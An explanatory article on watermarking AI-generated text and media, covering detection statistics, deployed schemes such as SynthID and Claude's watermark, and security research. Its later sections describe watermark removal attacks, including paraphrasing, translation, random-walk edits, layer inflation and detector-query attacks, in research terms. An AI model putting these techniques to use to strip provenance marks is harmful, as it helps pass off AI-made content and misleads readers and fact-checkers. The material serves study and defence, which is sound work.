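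Google tested how watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of live Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions also found no significant difference. This is strong evidence that ordinary chatbot users don't notice the mark, although the live test relied on users who chose to leave a rating.

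### Why short passages fail

The green-list test asks how surprising the number of green words would be in unmarked text. For a passage of *T* tokens with *G* green ones,

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked 200-token passage should contain about 100 green ones. With 130, *z* = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2, a score that about 1 in 100,000 unmarked passages would reach. A 40-token passage with the same share of green tokens, 26 out of 40, has a *z* of only about 1.9, which about 1 in 35 unmarked passages would reach.

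Those odds use a bell curve to approximate the count. An exact calculation for the short passage gives about 1 in 25, so the approximation makes weak evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* uses the exact calculation partly for this reason.

When half the vocabulary is green, the formula simplifies to *z* = 2(*s* − ½)√*T*, where *s* is the green share and *T* is the number of tokens. A passage that is 65% green must be 178 tokens long to reach Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of *z* = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A passage that is 55% green exceeds one half by only a third as much, so it must be nine times as long, or 1,600 tokens.

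The calculation also assumes that each token provides independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times could contain fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

### Why code and facts carry less signal

A key can influence only choices that the model leaves open. Entropy measures how open a choice is:

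*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The choice among the four words for the soup has an entropy of about 1.8 bits. If a model gives "4" a 99% chance after "2 + 2 =", with one alternative at 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If the green list contains the alternative but not "4", the model still writes "4" 93% of the time with δ at 2. When two words are equally likely and only one is green, the same boost gives the green word an 88% chance.

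In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test on 200-token continuations of news-like text, the detector found 98.4% of watermarked passages at *z* = 4. It missed mainly low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced a memorised text. It found every watermarked passage in the top three-quarters by entropy.

Code has the same problem, because many tokens have to be exact for a program to run. Comments and other arbitrary wording leave more room for a watermark. Names, dates and standard terms can constrain a factual answer just as much. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer choices for the next word, so the problem may grow as models improve.

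Detection can also vary by language, but the evidence conflicts. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages. *TextSeal* (2026) tested a Gumbel-max watermark in five languages and found the strongest detection in Arabic and Chinese and the weakest in Japanese, at 51%. It attributes the Japanese result partly to lower entropy in Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts, but that explanation is doubtful because detection in Chinese was among the strongest.

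### Claude's watermark

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Other large providers followed in 2026 as the EU's marking requirement took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark is on by default, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that users cannot turn it off. It applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it by region.

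According to Anthropic, a watermark detector can estimate the likelihood that Claude was involved in a text. It can't distinguish a passage that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. A missing watermark doesn't rule out AI involvement, since the text may be too short for detection or carry another company's watermark. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation.

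Text that Claude proofreads may carry a detectable watermark, depending on the document's length and how much Claude rewrites. The mark can only be in words that Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas will probably leave too little to detect. But Axios's *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by a person could end up with an AI signature after Claude cleans it up.

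A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. A detector could therefore flag an author's own essay after Claude translated it into English. The flag would be correct for the translation, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the author of not writing the essay.

In August Anthropic promised a detection API that would let other organisations' software check text. By early December it was in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The preview is open to the kinds of organisation that get free access under the EU Code, such as fact-checkers, and to selected businesses that have to check their own output. Members of the public still can't test a suspicious paragraph, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

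Anthropic has also added watermarks to many models released before August. On six of them, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words. A developer could therefore lose the watermark by accident.

### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI took longer to release a text watermark, although Willison (2024) noted that it had already had working prototypes for a couple of years. In October 2026 it announced its watermark, textGrain. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. API customers anywhere can switch the mark on for selected models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the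 detector.

textGrain tries to keep more of the model's natural variety. Li Xiang, the first author of its technical report, gave a simplified example to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average stays at 50%, and even with a fixed key either word can still appear. An "entropy budget" limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up.

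OpenAI's detector, set to a target false positive rate of 1%, detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. A 1% false positive rate is too high for routine checks on students who mostly write their own essays, as it is for platforms where fakes are rare.

Mistral set a stricter target when it announced a watermark called Keyrings on 2 December. It builds on Aaronson's method but uses several secret keys, so the same prompt can still produce varied answers. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Google, OpenAI and Mistral have each reported that their method matches or beats the alternatives they tried. Those comparisons used different models, texts and settings, so they don't establish which method is best.

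### Edits and paraphrases

In a scheme that scores each token using the previous four, changing one token can disturb five positions, its own and the next four. If someone changes 10% of tokens at random, about 59% of positions keep all five tokens intact (0.9⁵). If they change 25%, about 24% do.

In OpenAI's own tests on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. An editor who is only improving the style could make that many changes.

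Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that textGrain has a narrower detectable range than Aaronson's method. They consider texts of growing length *n* in which a share of about *n*^(−*p*) of the tokens still carries the mark, and the uncertainty of each token is about *n*^(−*q*). Larger values of *p* mean heavier editing, and larger values of *q* mean more predictable text. Detection is possible in the long run if

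- 2*p* + *q* < 1 for Aaronson's method
- *p* + *q* < ½ for textGrain in its basic setting.

With *p* and *q* both at 0.3, Aaronson's mark remains detectable in long enough texts, but textGrain's does not. The theorem describes a trend as texts grow, so it doesn't give the detection rate for a particular 400-token essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that variety doesn't require this loss by constructing another scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain fails.

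A watermark is less likely to survive paraphrasing by another model than scattered synonym changes, because paraphrasing can also change the order and number of sentences. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that some users who objected to Claude's watermark called it useless because it was easy to remove, while others called it inescapable. The first description is closer to the truth for short or heavily rewritten text, and the second for long text copied unchanged.

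### What translation destroys

Translating a text with another system replaces nearly every token, including the ones a detector uses to reconstruct the choices made with the key. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, generated 200-token English answers to 500 prompts with two 7-billion-parameter models and three watermarking schemes, then had GPT-3.5 translate the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

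For each model and scheme, the watermark score changed by an average of 84–98% of its original value. The watermark survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese. French and German are closer to English and may share many words with it, but the watermark's lists depend on exact tokens.

He and colleagues also tested translation as a deliberate attack by someone who knows nothing about the watermark. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the attack reduced the AUC of the three schemes to between 0.54 and 0.67 without making the answers worse. The experiment predates the watermarks now in Claude and ChatGPT, but Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that translation can defeat theirs.

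X-SIR, a fix proposed by He and colleagues, puts words that are translations of each other on the same list. If "dog" is green, so is the French "chien". The lists also have to depend on the meaning of the preceding text, because translation changes its exact words too. Across their translation tests, X-SIR raised the true positive rate by an average of 0.448 and the AUC by an average of 0.221 over the scheme it was based on.

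X-SIR's gains were much larger for Chinese and Japanese than for French and German, which the model's vocabulary covered less well. The method relies on a bilingual dictionary of whole words, so it can't match the word fragments that many models use. An attacker can also choose a language that the dictionary leaves out. Zhiwei He and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) extends the idea of marking meaning by tying the watermark to the meaning of both the context and the candidate words. The method represents meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. The signal is therefore more likely to survive when someone replaces a word with a synonym or translation, even if no dictionary entry links the two words.

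Other schemes mark whole sentences. The model writes several versions of a sentence and outputs one whose meaning falls in a region the key selects. Swapping a few words rarely moves a sentence out of its region. But *SAMark* (2026) points out that many of these schemes choose the region based on the preceding sentence, so reordering, splitting or merging sentences makes the detector check the wrong regions.

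Two recent designs address this. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats the sentences as a sequence of secret bits. Its detector tries several ways of dividing up the text and looks for the best match, much as a spelling checker can match a word with a missing letter. *SemField* (2026) scores the document as a whole, and its score provably stays the same if someone reorders intact sentences.

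Watermarking translations is a separate problem because the source text leaves the model few choices. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.87 for its own method on this task. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that a competing token-level method detected watermarked translations almost perfectly but reduced their measured quality by about 6%. So although Anthropic states that Claude's translations carry a watermark, a detector may not find it in every short one.

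### A few hundred words after translation

To settle real disputes, a text watermark would have to remain detectable in a passage of about 300 words after an independent system, not chosen by the developer, has translated or paraphrased it. A reasonable target is to detect 95% of such passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with separate results for each language and for factual text. The X-SIR watermark is still far from this target, since He and colleagues tested it against attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

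Better statistics alone won't close the gap for marks in individual tokens. If a fraction *f* of the signal survives, the green surplus shrinks to *f* times its original size and the required length grows by a factor of 1/*f*². The 65% green passage that needed 178 tokens would need about 710 if half its signal survived, and about 4,450 (more than 3,000 words) if a fifth survived.

Watermarks in meaning could survive better, but they offer fewer places to put a signal. A 300-word passage might have 20 sentences. If each sentence gives a yes-or-no result with even odds in unmarked text, at least 16 must match the key for a false positive rate below 1%, and 18 for a rate below 0.1%. At the stricter threshold, detection fails if translation spoils more than two sentences, even if the model marked all 20. A continuous score such as SemField's can provide more evidence per sentence than a yes-or-no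 result, so it is a more promising way to detect watermarks in short passages.

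## Watermarks in images, audio and video

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a short passage of text. A 512-by-512 picture has about 262,000 pixels, and viewers won't notice a slight change in most of them. The main methods either alter the finished picture or control the random noise that an image model starts from.

### One network to write the mark, another to read it

Google marks finished pictures. *SynthID-Image* describes two neural networks that train together. The encoder returns a copy of an image with a faint pattern added, and the decoder scores any image for the presence of that pattern. Each round of training has four steps:

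1. The encoder marks an image.
2. The software applies a random edit, such as a crop, a colour filter or heavy compression, to the marked copy and to the original.
3. The decoder judges whether each version carries the mark.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping the marked copy close to the original.

In symbols, training minimises the average of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), marked) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), unmarked), with *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

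Here *x* is the image, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder, τ the random edit and ℓ a penalty for a wrong answer. The function *d* measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark more robust but easier to see.

Automatic measures of visual quality missed obvious flaws, so Google had people judge the images. Staff compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, and the goal was for them to identify the marked copy only about half the time. Outside raters saw one image at a time and looked for flaws, since ordinary users never see the original. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures are especially hard to mark invisibly. A provider can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, so a missing watermark on a simple logo is very weak evidence that a person drew it.

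The mark can also carry a message, called the payload, which can identify the model or company behind an image. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, stores 136 bits. After everyday edits, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would recover the whole message only about 57% of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). The real rate should be higher because errors probably cluster in the most damaged images. A provider can also add spare bits to correct errors. Google trains detection separately from reading the payload, so the decoder can still find a mark whose message is damaged.

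Google compared SynthID-O with published watermarks on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit. The true positive rates below are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Edits at full strength | Combined edits at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
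| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 27.5% |

StegaStamp also left the most visible flaws, so SynthID-O's better results did not come from a more visible mark. But Google chose the edits and their strengths, and it ran the competing systems at their default settings. The 30 edits also leave out a now common one, in which another generative model redraws the picture and may erase the mark. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) gave some outside support for Google's results. A French account of that article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, reports that the mark was particularly resistant to edits and compression, but that poor interoperability between platforms limits its usefulness.

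A detector also has to turn its score into a verdict. *SynthID-Image* recommends comparing the score with those of *n* images known to be unmarked. If *m* of them score at least as high as the new image, then

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*).

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked comparison images score at least as high as the image being tested, *p* is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. A detector with a 0.1% limit on false positives would report a watermark. A similar comparison with marked images tests whether the watermark is absent, and the detector can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. The limit on false positives holds only if uploaded files resemble the comparison images. A detector calibrated on clean photographs could make more mistakes on heavily filtered ones.

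### Putting the mark in the starting noise

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. The noise is a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are positive. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from 16,384 of them. The starting noise, the prompt and the settings together determine the picture. Software can approximately reverse the process to estimate the starting noise from a finished image, and this works fairly well even without the prompt.

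*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier scheme that hides a message using a pseudorandom error-correcting code. The code turns the message into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recover the message even if some of the bits have flipped.

1. Use the secret key to encode the message as a string of bits, one for each number in the noise.
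2. Draw the noise as usual. Keep the size of each number, but make it positive if its bit is 1 and negative if its bit is 0.
3. Generate the picture from this noise.
4. To check a picture, reverse the process and estimate the starting noise.
5. Read each positive number as 1 and each negative number as 0, then decode the bits with the key. If the original message comes out, the picture carries the watermark.

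Suppose the first four numbers are 0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and the first four bits are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The model then starts from 0.8, 1.3, −0.2 and −0.5. After someone compresses the picture, the estimate of these numbers might be 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6, which reads as 1, 1, 1, 0. The third bit is wrong. Small numbers like −0.2 are the most likely to change sign, but a code thousands of bits long can tolerate many such errors.

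A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so noise values with random-looking signs still look like ordinary noise. If the cryptographic assumptions behind the code hold, no practical test can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key, even with many examples of each. The mark therefore has no noticeable effect on quality. It also avoids the loss of variety that a fixed pattern can cause, because the encoder generates new bits for each picture. However, being undetectable without the key does not make the mark hard to remove.

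*SynthID-Image* explains why Google chose to mark finished pictures rather than the noise from which a diffusion model makes them. A mark in the noise depends on the model, so a company with many models might need many detectors. Detecting that mark requires reversing the diffusion, which takes much more computation than running a decoder once, and Google expects to check images far more often than it makes them. An encoder that works on finished pictures can also mark any image, including a camera photograph edited with AI.

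Simple edits can also interfere with watermarks in the noise. Flipping a picture left to right puts the recovered signs in the wrong order, so the detector has to try the mirror image too. *SynthID-Image* notes that the published tests of Gaussian Shading, another noise-based watermark, left out flips and rotations. Marking the noise suits a company with one diffusion model and strict image-quality requirements better than it suits a shared public detector.

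### Frames, recordings and cuts

Google DeepMind (2024) builds on its image and audio methods to watermark every frame of a video. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If the frames' scores were independent, averaging them would reduce chance fluctuations by a factor of about 15 (√240). The real gain is smaller because neighbouring frames are alike and compression tends to damage them in the same way.

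Editing can reverse that gain. If someone inserts half a second of AI-made footage into ten seconds of real video, only about 12 of the 240 frames carry a mark. A score averaged over the whole clip would have about a twentieth of the signal of a fully marked clip. A detector could find those frames by checking short stretches separately, but each extra check adds another chance of a false positive, so the detector would need a stricter threshold.

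A video's sound and picture can also come from different sources. A video with real footage and an AI-generated voice might have a watermark only in its soundtrack, so a useful detector has to report on sound and picture separately.

An audio watermark is in the sound wave, which gains echo and background noise and loses some frequencies when someone plays a clip through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone. Filming a screen adds glare and distorts the picture's shape. The EU Code lists filming a screen among the ordinary processing that marks should survive, but *SynthID-Image* reports detection rates only for still images and describes research on audio and video watermarks as sparse. Its figure of 99.98% therefore doesn't measure detection in a re-recorded voice message.

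### SynthID's growth in 2026

*SynthID-Image* reported in October 2025 that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. By mid-2026 the company was reporting over 100 billion images and videos, plus more than 60,000 years of audio, according to TalkAndroid's *It's official*. The number of images and videos had passed 180 billion by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These counts aren't strictly comparable, because the first included individual frames and the later ones count whole videos, but growth has clearly been very fast.

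Adoption by other companies matters more for detection, because a fact-checker rarely knows which generator made a suspicious image. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Apple followed in October. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) reports that the update marks pictures from Apple's Image Playground and some photographs edited with AI. When Google's public detector opened on 7 October, it did not cover Apple, but support was due soon, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

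Identifying AI-generated images also depends more on the invisible mark since Google made its visible label optional in August (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Viewers of an unlabelled picture now have to suspect that it is AI-generated and check it themselves.

Such wide use makes mistakes in the encoder hard to correct. Google can update its decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in billions of files that people have already copied. New detectors must still read the old marks, and *SynthID-Image* warns that weaknesses can carry over from one version to the next.

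### A fake senator and some confused answers

In summer 2026, a picture that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because he had been in hospital since June and had hardly appeared in public. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture. The Next Web adds that as people passed the picture between platforms, the watermark survived screenshots, which would have removed any metadata.

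In September the mark exposed another fake, a photo of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced it to OpenAI's tools. In both cases the forger had used a generator that adds the mark and had not removed it.

Several of the worst errors in 2026 came from asking a chatbot to run the check. The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to examine a picture from the White House that someone had altered to make an activist appear to sob during an arrest. Three tests produced three different answers: that Google's AI had made the image, that the image was authentic, and that Google's AI had not made it.

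Lead Stories found a more systematic fault in July. Schenk's *Warning* describes four test conversations that mixed real and AI-made photos and videos. In each one, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when asked about the second. It labelled a real video as AI-made when the video followed a fake, and failed to flag a fake that followed a real one. The watermark decoder may have worked correctly throughout. Google confirmed a fix on 16 July, and Lead Stories verified it with its own tests.

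A tool can correctly detect an AI-made image but give a false explanation of it. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) gave Gemini an AI-made picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini labelled it as AI-generated or edited but described the original as a real photograph of the two men from March 2024, which might have led a reader to conclude that only the mascot was fake. Novak could find no such photograph.

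The separate website that Google opened in October avoids the problem of a chatbot retelling the result, but Novak expects many people will still take a missing watermark as a sign that a picture is real.

Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the detector, or the way it presented its results, was at least partly at fault. Still, the politicians had a reason to deny using AI, and some may not have known what their phone or a colleague's software had done to a picture.

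An error rate can't be calculated from five images without knowing how many real images were checked. The five images don't contradict the laboratory results either, because the detector checks so many images that even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce many false flags. Photographs of politicians are among those people are most likely to check, and a false flag on one could do unusual damage.

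### What "made or edited" can mean

A watermark can correctly indicate that AI was used on an image and still mislead people about whether the scene is real. Google announced in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that it would watermark photographs changed with Reimagine, a tool that uses generative AI to alter part of a picture. An edited photograph of a real event can therefore carry the same watermark as a scene that never happened. Very small edits, such as changing the colour of a flower in the background, may leave no detectable watermark.

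Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* gives an example of the difficulty, although it does not mention SynthID. John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shared a picture from a press event in which the writing on the signs was garbled. Agency photographs showed a very similar scene with clear writing. The party said somebody had quickly edited the picture to enhance a billboard obscured by sunlight, and that the people were "100% real". It did not directly answer whether the editor had used AI. If the editing software had added a watermark, a detector would have been right to flag the picture, even though the event took place.

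A watermark often leaves questions that other evidence has to settle. When people shared a picture of a huge crowd as a photograph of a march on 16 May, Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* found a SynthID watermark, which showed only that Google's tools had made or edited the picture. The picture had been online since at least February, so it could not show the march.

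It would help if detectors showed which parts of an image carry the watermark. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detector can identify the marked regions of a partly edited image. But the size of an edit is a poor measure of how misleading it is. The White House picture changed the meaning of an arrest by altering mainly one person's expression, whereas replacing an entire grey sky might mislead nobody about anything important.

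One bit of the payload could record whether the software generated a picture from scratch or edited a photograph. In Google's hardest test, which combined several strong edits, the decoder read 89.5% of payload bits correctly. If the encoder stored the generated-or-edited bit nine times and the decoder took the majority value, the result would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, provided the errors were independent. They probably aren't, so the real error rate would be higher, but the nine copies would take up a small part of a 136-bit payload.

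A good test of such a system would use real photographs with known changes, from brightness corrections to a replaced face, as well as fully generated scenes. It would report how often the detector correctly identified the kind of change and its location after screenshots and compression, and how often it flagged photographs made without AI tools. Since phones now apply some edits with little effort from their owners, the test should also measure what people conclude from the words "made or edited with AI".

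## How secure watermarks can be against removal and forgery

Screenshots and compression damage a watermark by accident, but an attacker can look for the most damaging changes and keep making them until the detector finds nothing. The best-known theoretical result on such attackers is that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can stop them.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if four premises hold:

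- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes, each with at least a fixed chance *p* of preserving quality.
- Repeated changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough of them (the mixing time, *t*) the result no longer depends on the starting point.
- The detector rarely flags unmarked content.

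The attacker repeatedly makes a change and keeps it only if the quality holds. After a number of attempts proportional to *t*/*p*, the result is close to a random draw from all the good answers. The attacker chose the changes without the secret key, so the result doesn't depend on the key, and the detector flags it only as often as it flags unmarked content. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermarking scheme the provider uses.

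In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − FPR)/2, where FPR is the false positive rate. If that rate is 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The probability is halved because this version assumes only that answers of at least median quality are connected. Extending the assumption to nearly all answers raises the success rate to nearly 1 − FPR.

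The final answer has to be as good as the original, but its meaning can change. A student who wants a good grade will accept a different essay, but someone spreading a fabricated quotation needs to keep the exact words, so the theorem is less of a concern in that case.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on 200-token news passages from a 7-billion-parameter model. The average *z*-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual detection threshold of 4, and GPT-4 preferred the original passages only slightly. The attack also worked on two other text watermarks and two image watermarks.

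### Testing the premises

The premise about judging quality is plausible, because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. But *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) found that automated judges made many mistakes, which accumulate over hundreds of edits. Measured against human verdicts on 795 edited texts, the best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of only 77.4 out of 100. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so this obstacle has probably shrunk, as Zhang and colleagues predicted.

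The premise about small changes fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. This doesn't help the defender, because a provider can't watermark such an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a user keeps adding arbitrary conditions to a request until only one good answer remains, leaving the model no freedom to insert a mark. Models in 2023 could not follow such conditions reliably, but the example suggests that more capable models could favour the attacker.

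Mixing is the most doubtful premise. Harel-Canada and colleagues edited texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. In 4,555 tests, the models eventually identified the right one every time, so the edits had not erased all traces of the starting texts. However, an essay can keep its subject and structure after losing its watermark, so this result doesn't show that the watermarks survived. The measured removal rates are more useful. The attacks removed three text watermarks 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time once human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse.

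Ordinary paraphrasing takes much less work than hundreds of checked edits. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that its best paraphrasing attack succeeded on 14% of texts marked with SynthID-Text. An attack counted as successful only if the text's score fell below 0.5, the average for unmarked text. Only about half of unmarked texts would score that low, so a real detector would probably miss considerably more than 14% of the paraphrased texts.

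The random walk has worked better on images. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) applied it to pictures watermarked in their starting noise, using 50 rounds of small AI edits per picture. It removed the watermark from all 123 pictures in one test. In another, only 64 of 150 results stayed within a set limit on visible change, but the theorem guarantees equal quality, not close resemblance to the original.

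Some watermarks may still be useful. The theorem sets no upper limit on the mixing time, so removing a mark could take an impractical amount of work. It also doesn't cover attackers who must stay close to the original, and Zhang and colleagues accept that resisting them may be possible.

### A weakness in how SynthID-Text keeps score

A detector can also lose a mark through a poor choice of scoring. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, analysed the tournament that Google uses to choose each word. In marked text, the expected score for one layer of the tournament is

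(3 − *C*) / 4,

where *C* is the chance that two candidates in that layer are the same word. If they always differ, the expected score is 0.75. If they are always the same, it is 0.5, exactly as in unmarked text. Early layers narrow the field, so *C* approaches 1 in later ones, which then contribute chance variation but almost no signal.

A detector that takes a plain average of all the watermark's layers gets better at first and then worse as layers are added. On 100-token texts from Google's Gemma-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose from 4% with one layer to 88% with 28, then fell to 1% with 100. A Bayesian score, which weights each layer by how informative it should be, doesn't decline this way, but it takes more computation.

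Omidi and colleagues exploited the weakness with an attack that runs an extra tournament on the model's output. With five extra layers, the attack needs 32 samples from the model for every token. The averaging detector then caught 0–5% of the texts it had caught before the attack. The theory doesn't fully explain such a large drop. Five uninformative layers should dilute the signal only a little, and dilution can't push the average below 0.5, but it fell to 0.486.

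The ICLR 2026 version of this work is titled *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, which is broader than the evidence supports. The attack defeated the plain average, while the Google result that Omidi and colleagues cite as the state of the art used the Bayesian score. Their analysis is a good reason to use the Bayesian score, but it doesn't prove that Google's detector is broken.

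### Why an undetectable mark can still be removable

Some watermarks can be detected without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found SynthID-Text on a Gemma model just by prompting the model and analysing its replies.

The image watermark based on pseudorandom codes is designed to avoid this, because the bits, stored in the signs of its starting noise, look random. But anyone who knows the design knows that a bit flips when its noise value crosses zero, so a value of 0.02 needs a much smaller change to flip than a value of 1.5. An attacker who can estimate the noise therefore knows which bits are easiest to change, even without knowing what any of them mean.

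Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* that an attacker who uses this information can need as little as one-fifteenth of the distortion required when adding white noise (random noise spread evenly in all directions). The altered noise still looks like ordinary noise, so the image keeps its quality.

Their defence hides the boundary with a secret rotation. The rotation acts on a space with 16,384 dimensions, one for each noise value, and mixes all the values without changing their overall size, so the attacker no longer knows which directions lead to the boundary. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the code, such an attacker can do no better than adding white noise. The proof assumes that the attacker has examples of marked images but no access to a detector.

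### Four games and a factor of √2

Two of the same researchers, Lee and Chang, have since studied the case where the detector is public. They define security through games in which an attacker receives certain information and tries to achieve a goal. A scheme is secure if no practical attacker gains more than a negligible advantage over the stated baseline.

| Game | What the attacker receives | Goal | Scheme that passes |
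|---|---|---|---|
| IND0 | One image | Tell whether it is marked, better than by guessing | Gaussian Shading |
| IND1 | Many marked and unmarked images | Same as IND0, for a new image | Pseudorandom-code watermark |
| REM1 | Many marked and unmarked images | Remove the mark from a new image, better than white noise | Secret rotation |
| REM2 | The same, plus answers to a batch of detector queries | Same as REM1 | Lee and Chang's hybrid |

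The secret rotation fails in the last game because it is the same for every image. An attacker can gradually reconstruct the rotation by observing which random changes make a marked image fail detection. Lee and Chang did this with 16,384² queries, about 268 million, in roughly 23 hours on five GPUs. Once an attacker has the rotation, removing the watermark from other images takes little computation.

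Their new scheme adds a second rotation that is different for each image. To mark an image, the software takes these steps:

1. Draw a random number *r*.
2. Encode *r* in the signs of the first half of the noise.
3. Derive a second code from *r* and a secret key, and put it in the signs of the second half.
4. Rotate the second half using a rotation generated from *r*.
5. Rotate everything using a long-term secret rotation.

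The detector undoes the long-term rotation, reads *r* from the first half, uses *r* to undo the other rotation, and checks the second code. It reports a watermark only if both halves are readable.

The scheme makes the first half more tolerant of errors than the second. For 16,384 noise values, the formula in the proof requires the first half to tolerate an error rate about 3.7 percentage points higher. With that gap, undirected noise strong enough to break the first half will almost certainly break the second half too. The detector's answers therefore depend almost entirely on the second half, whose rotation is never used again, and reveal practically nothing about the long-term secret.

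The guarantee is

P(removal with a change of size ε) ≤ P(removal by white noise of size √2 ε) + a negligible amount.
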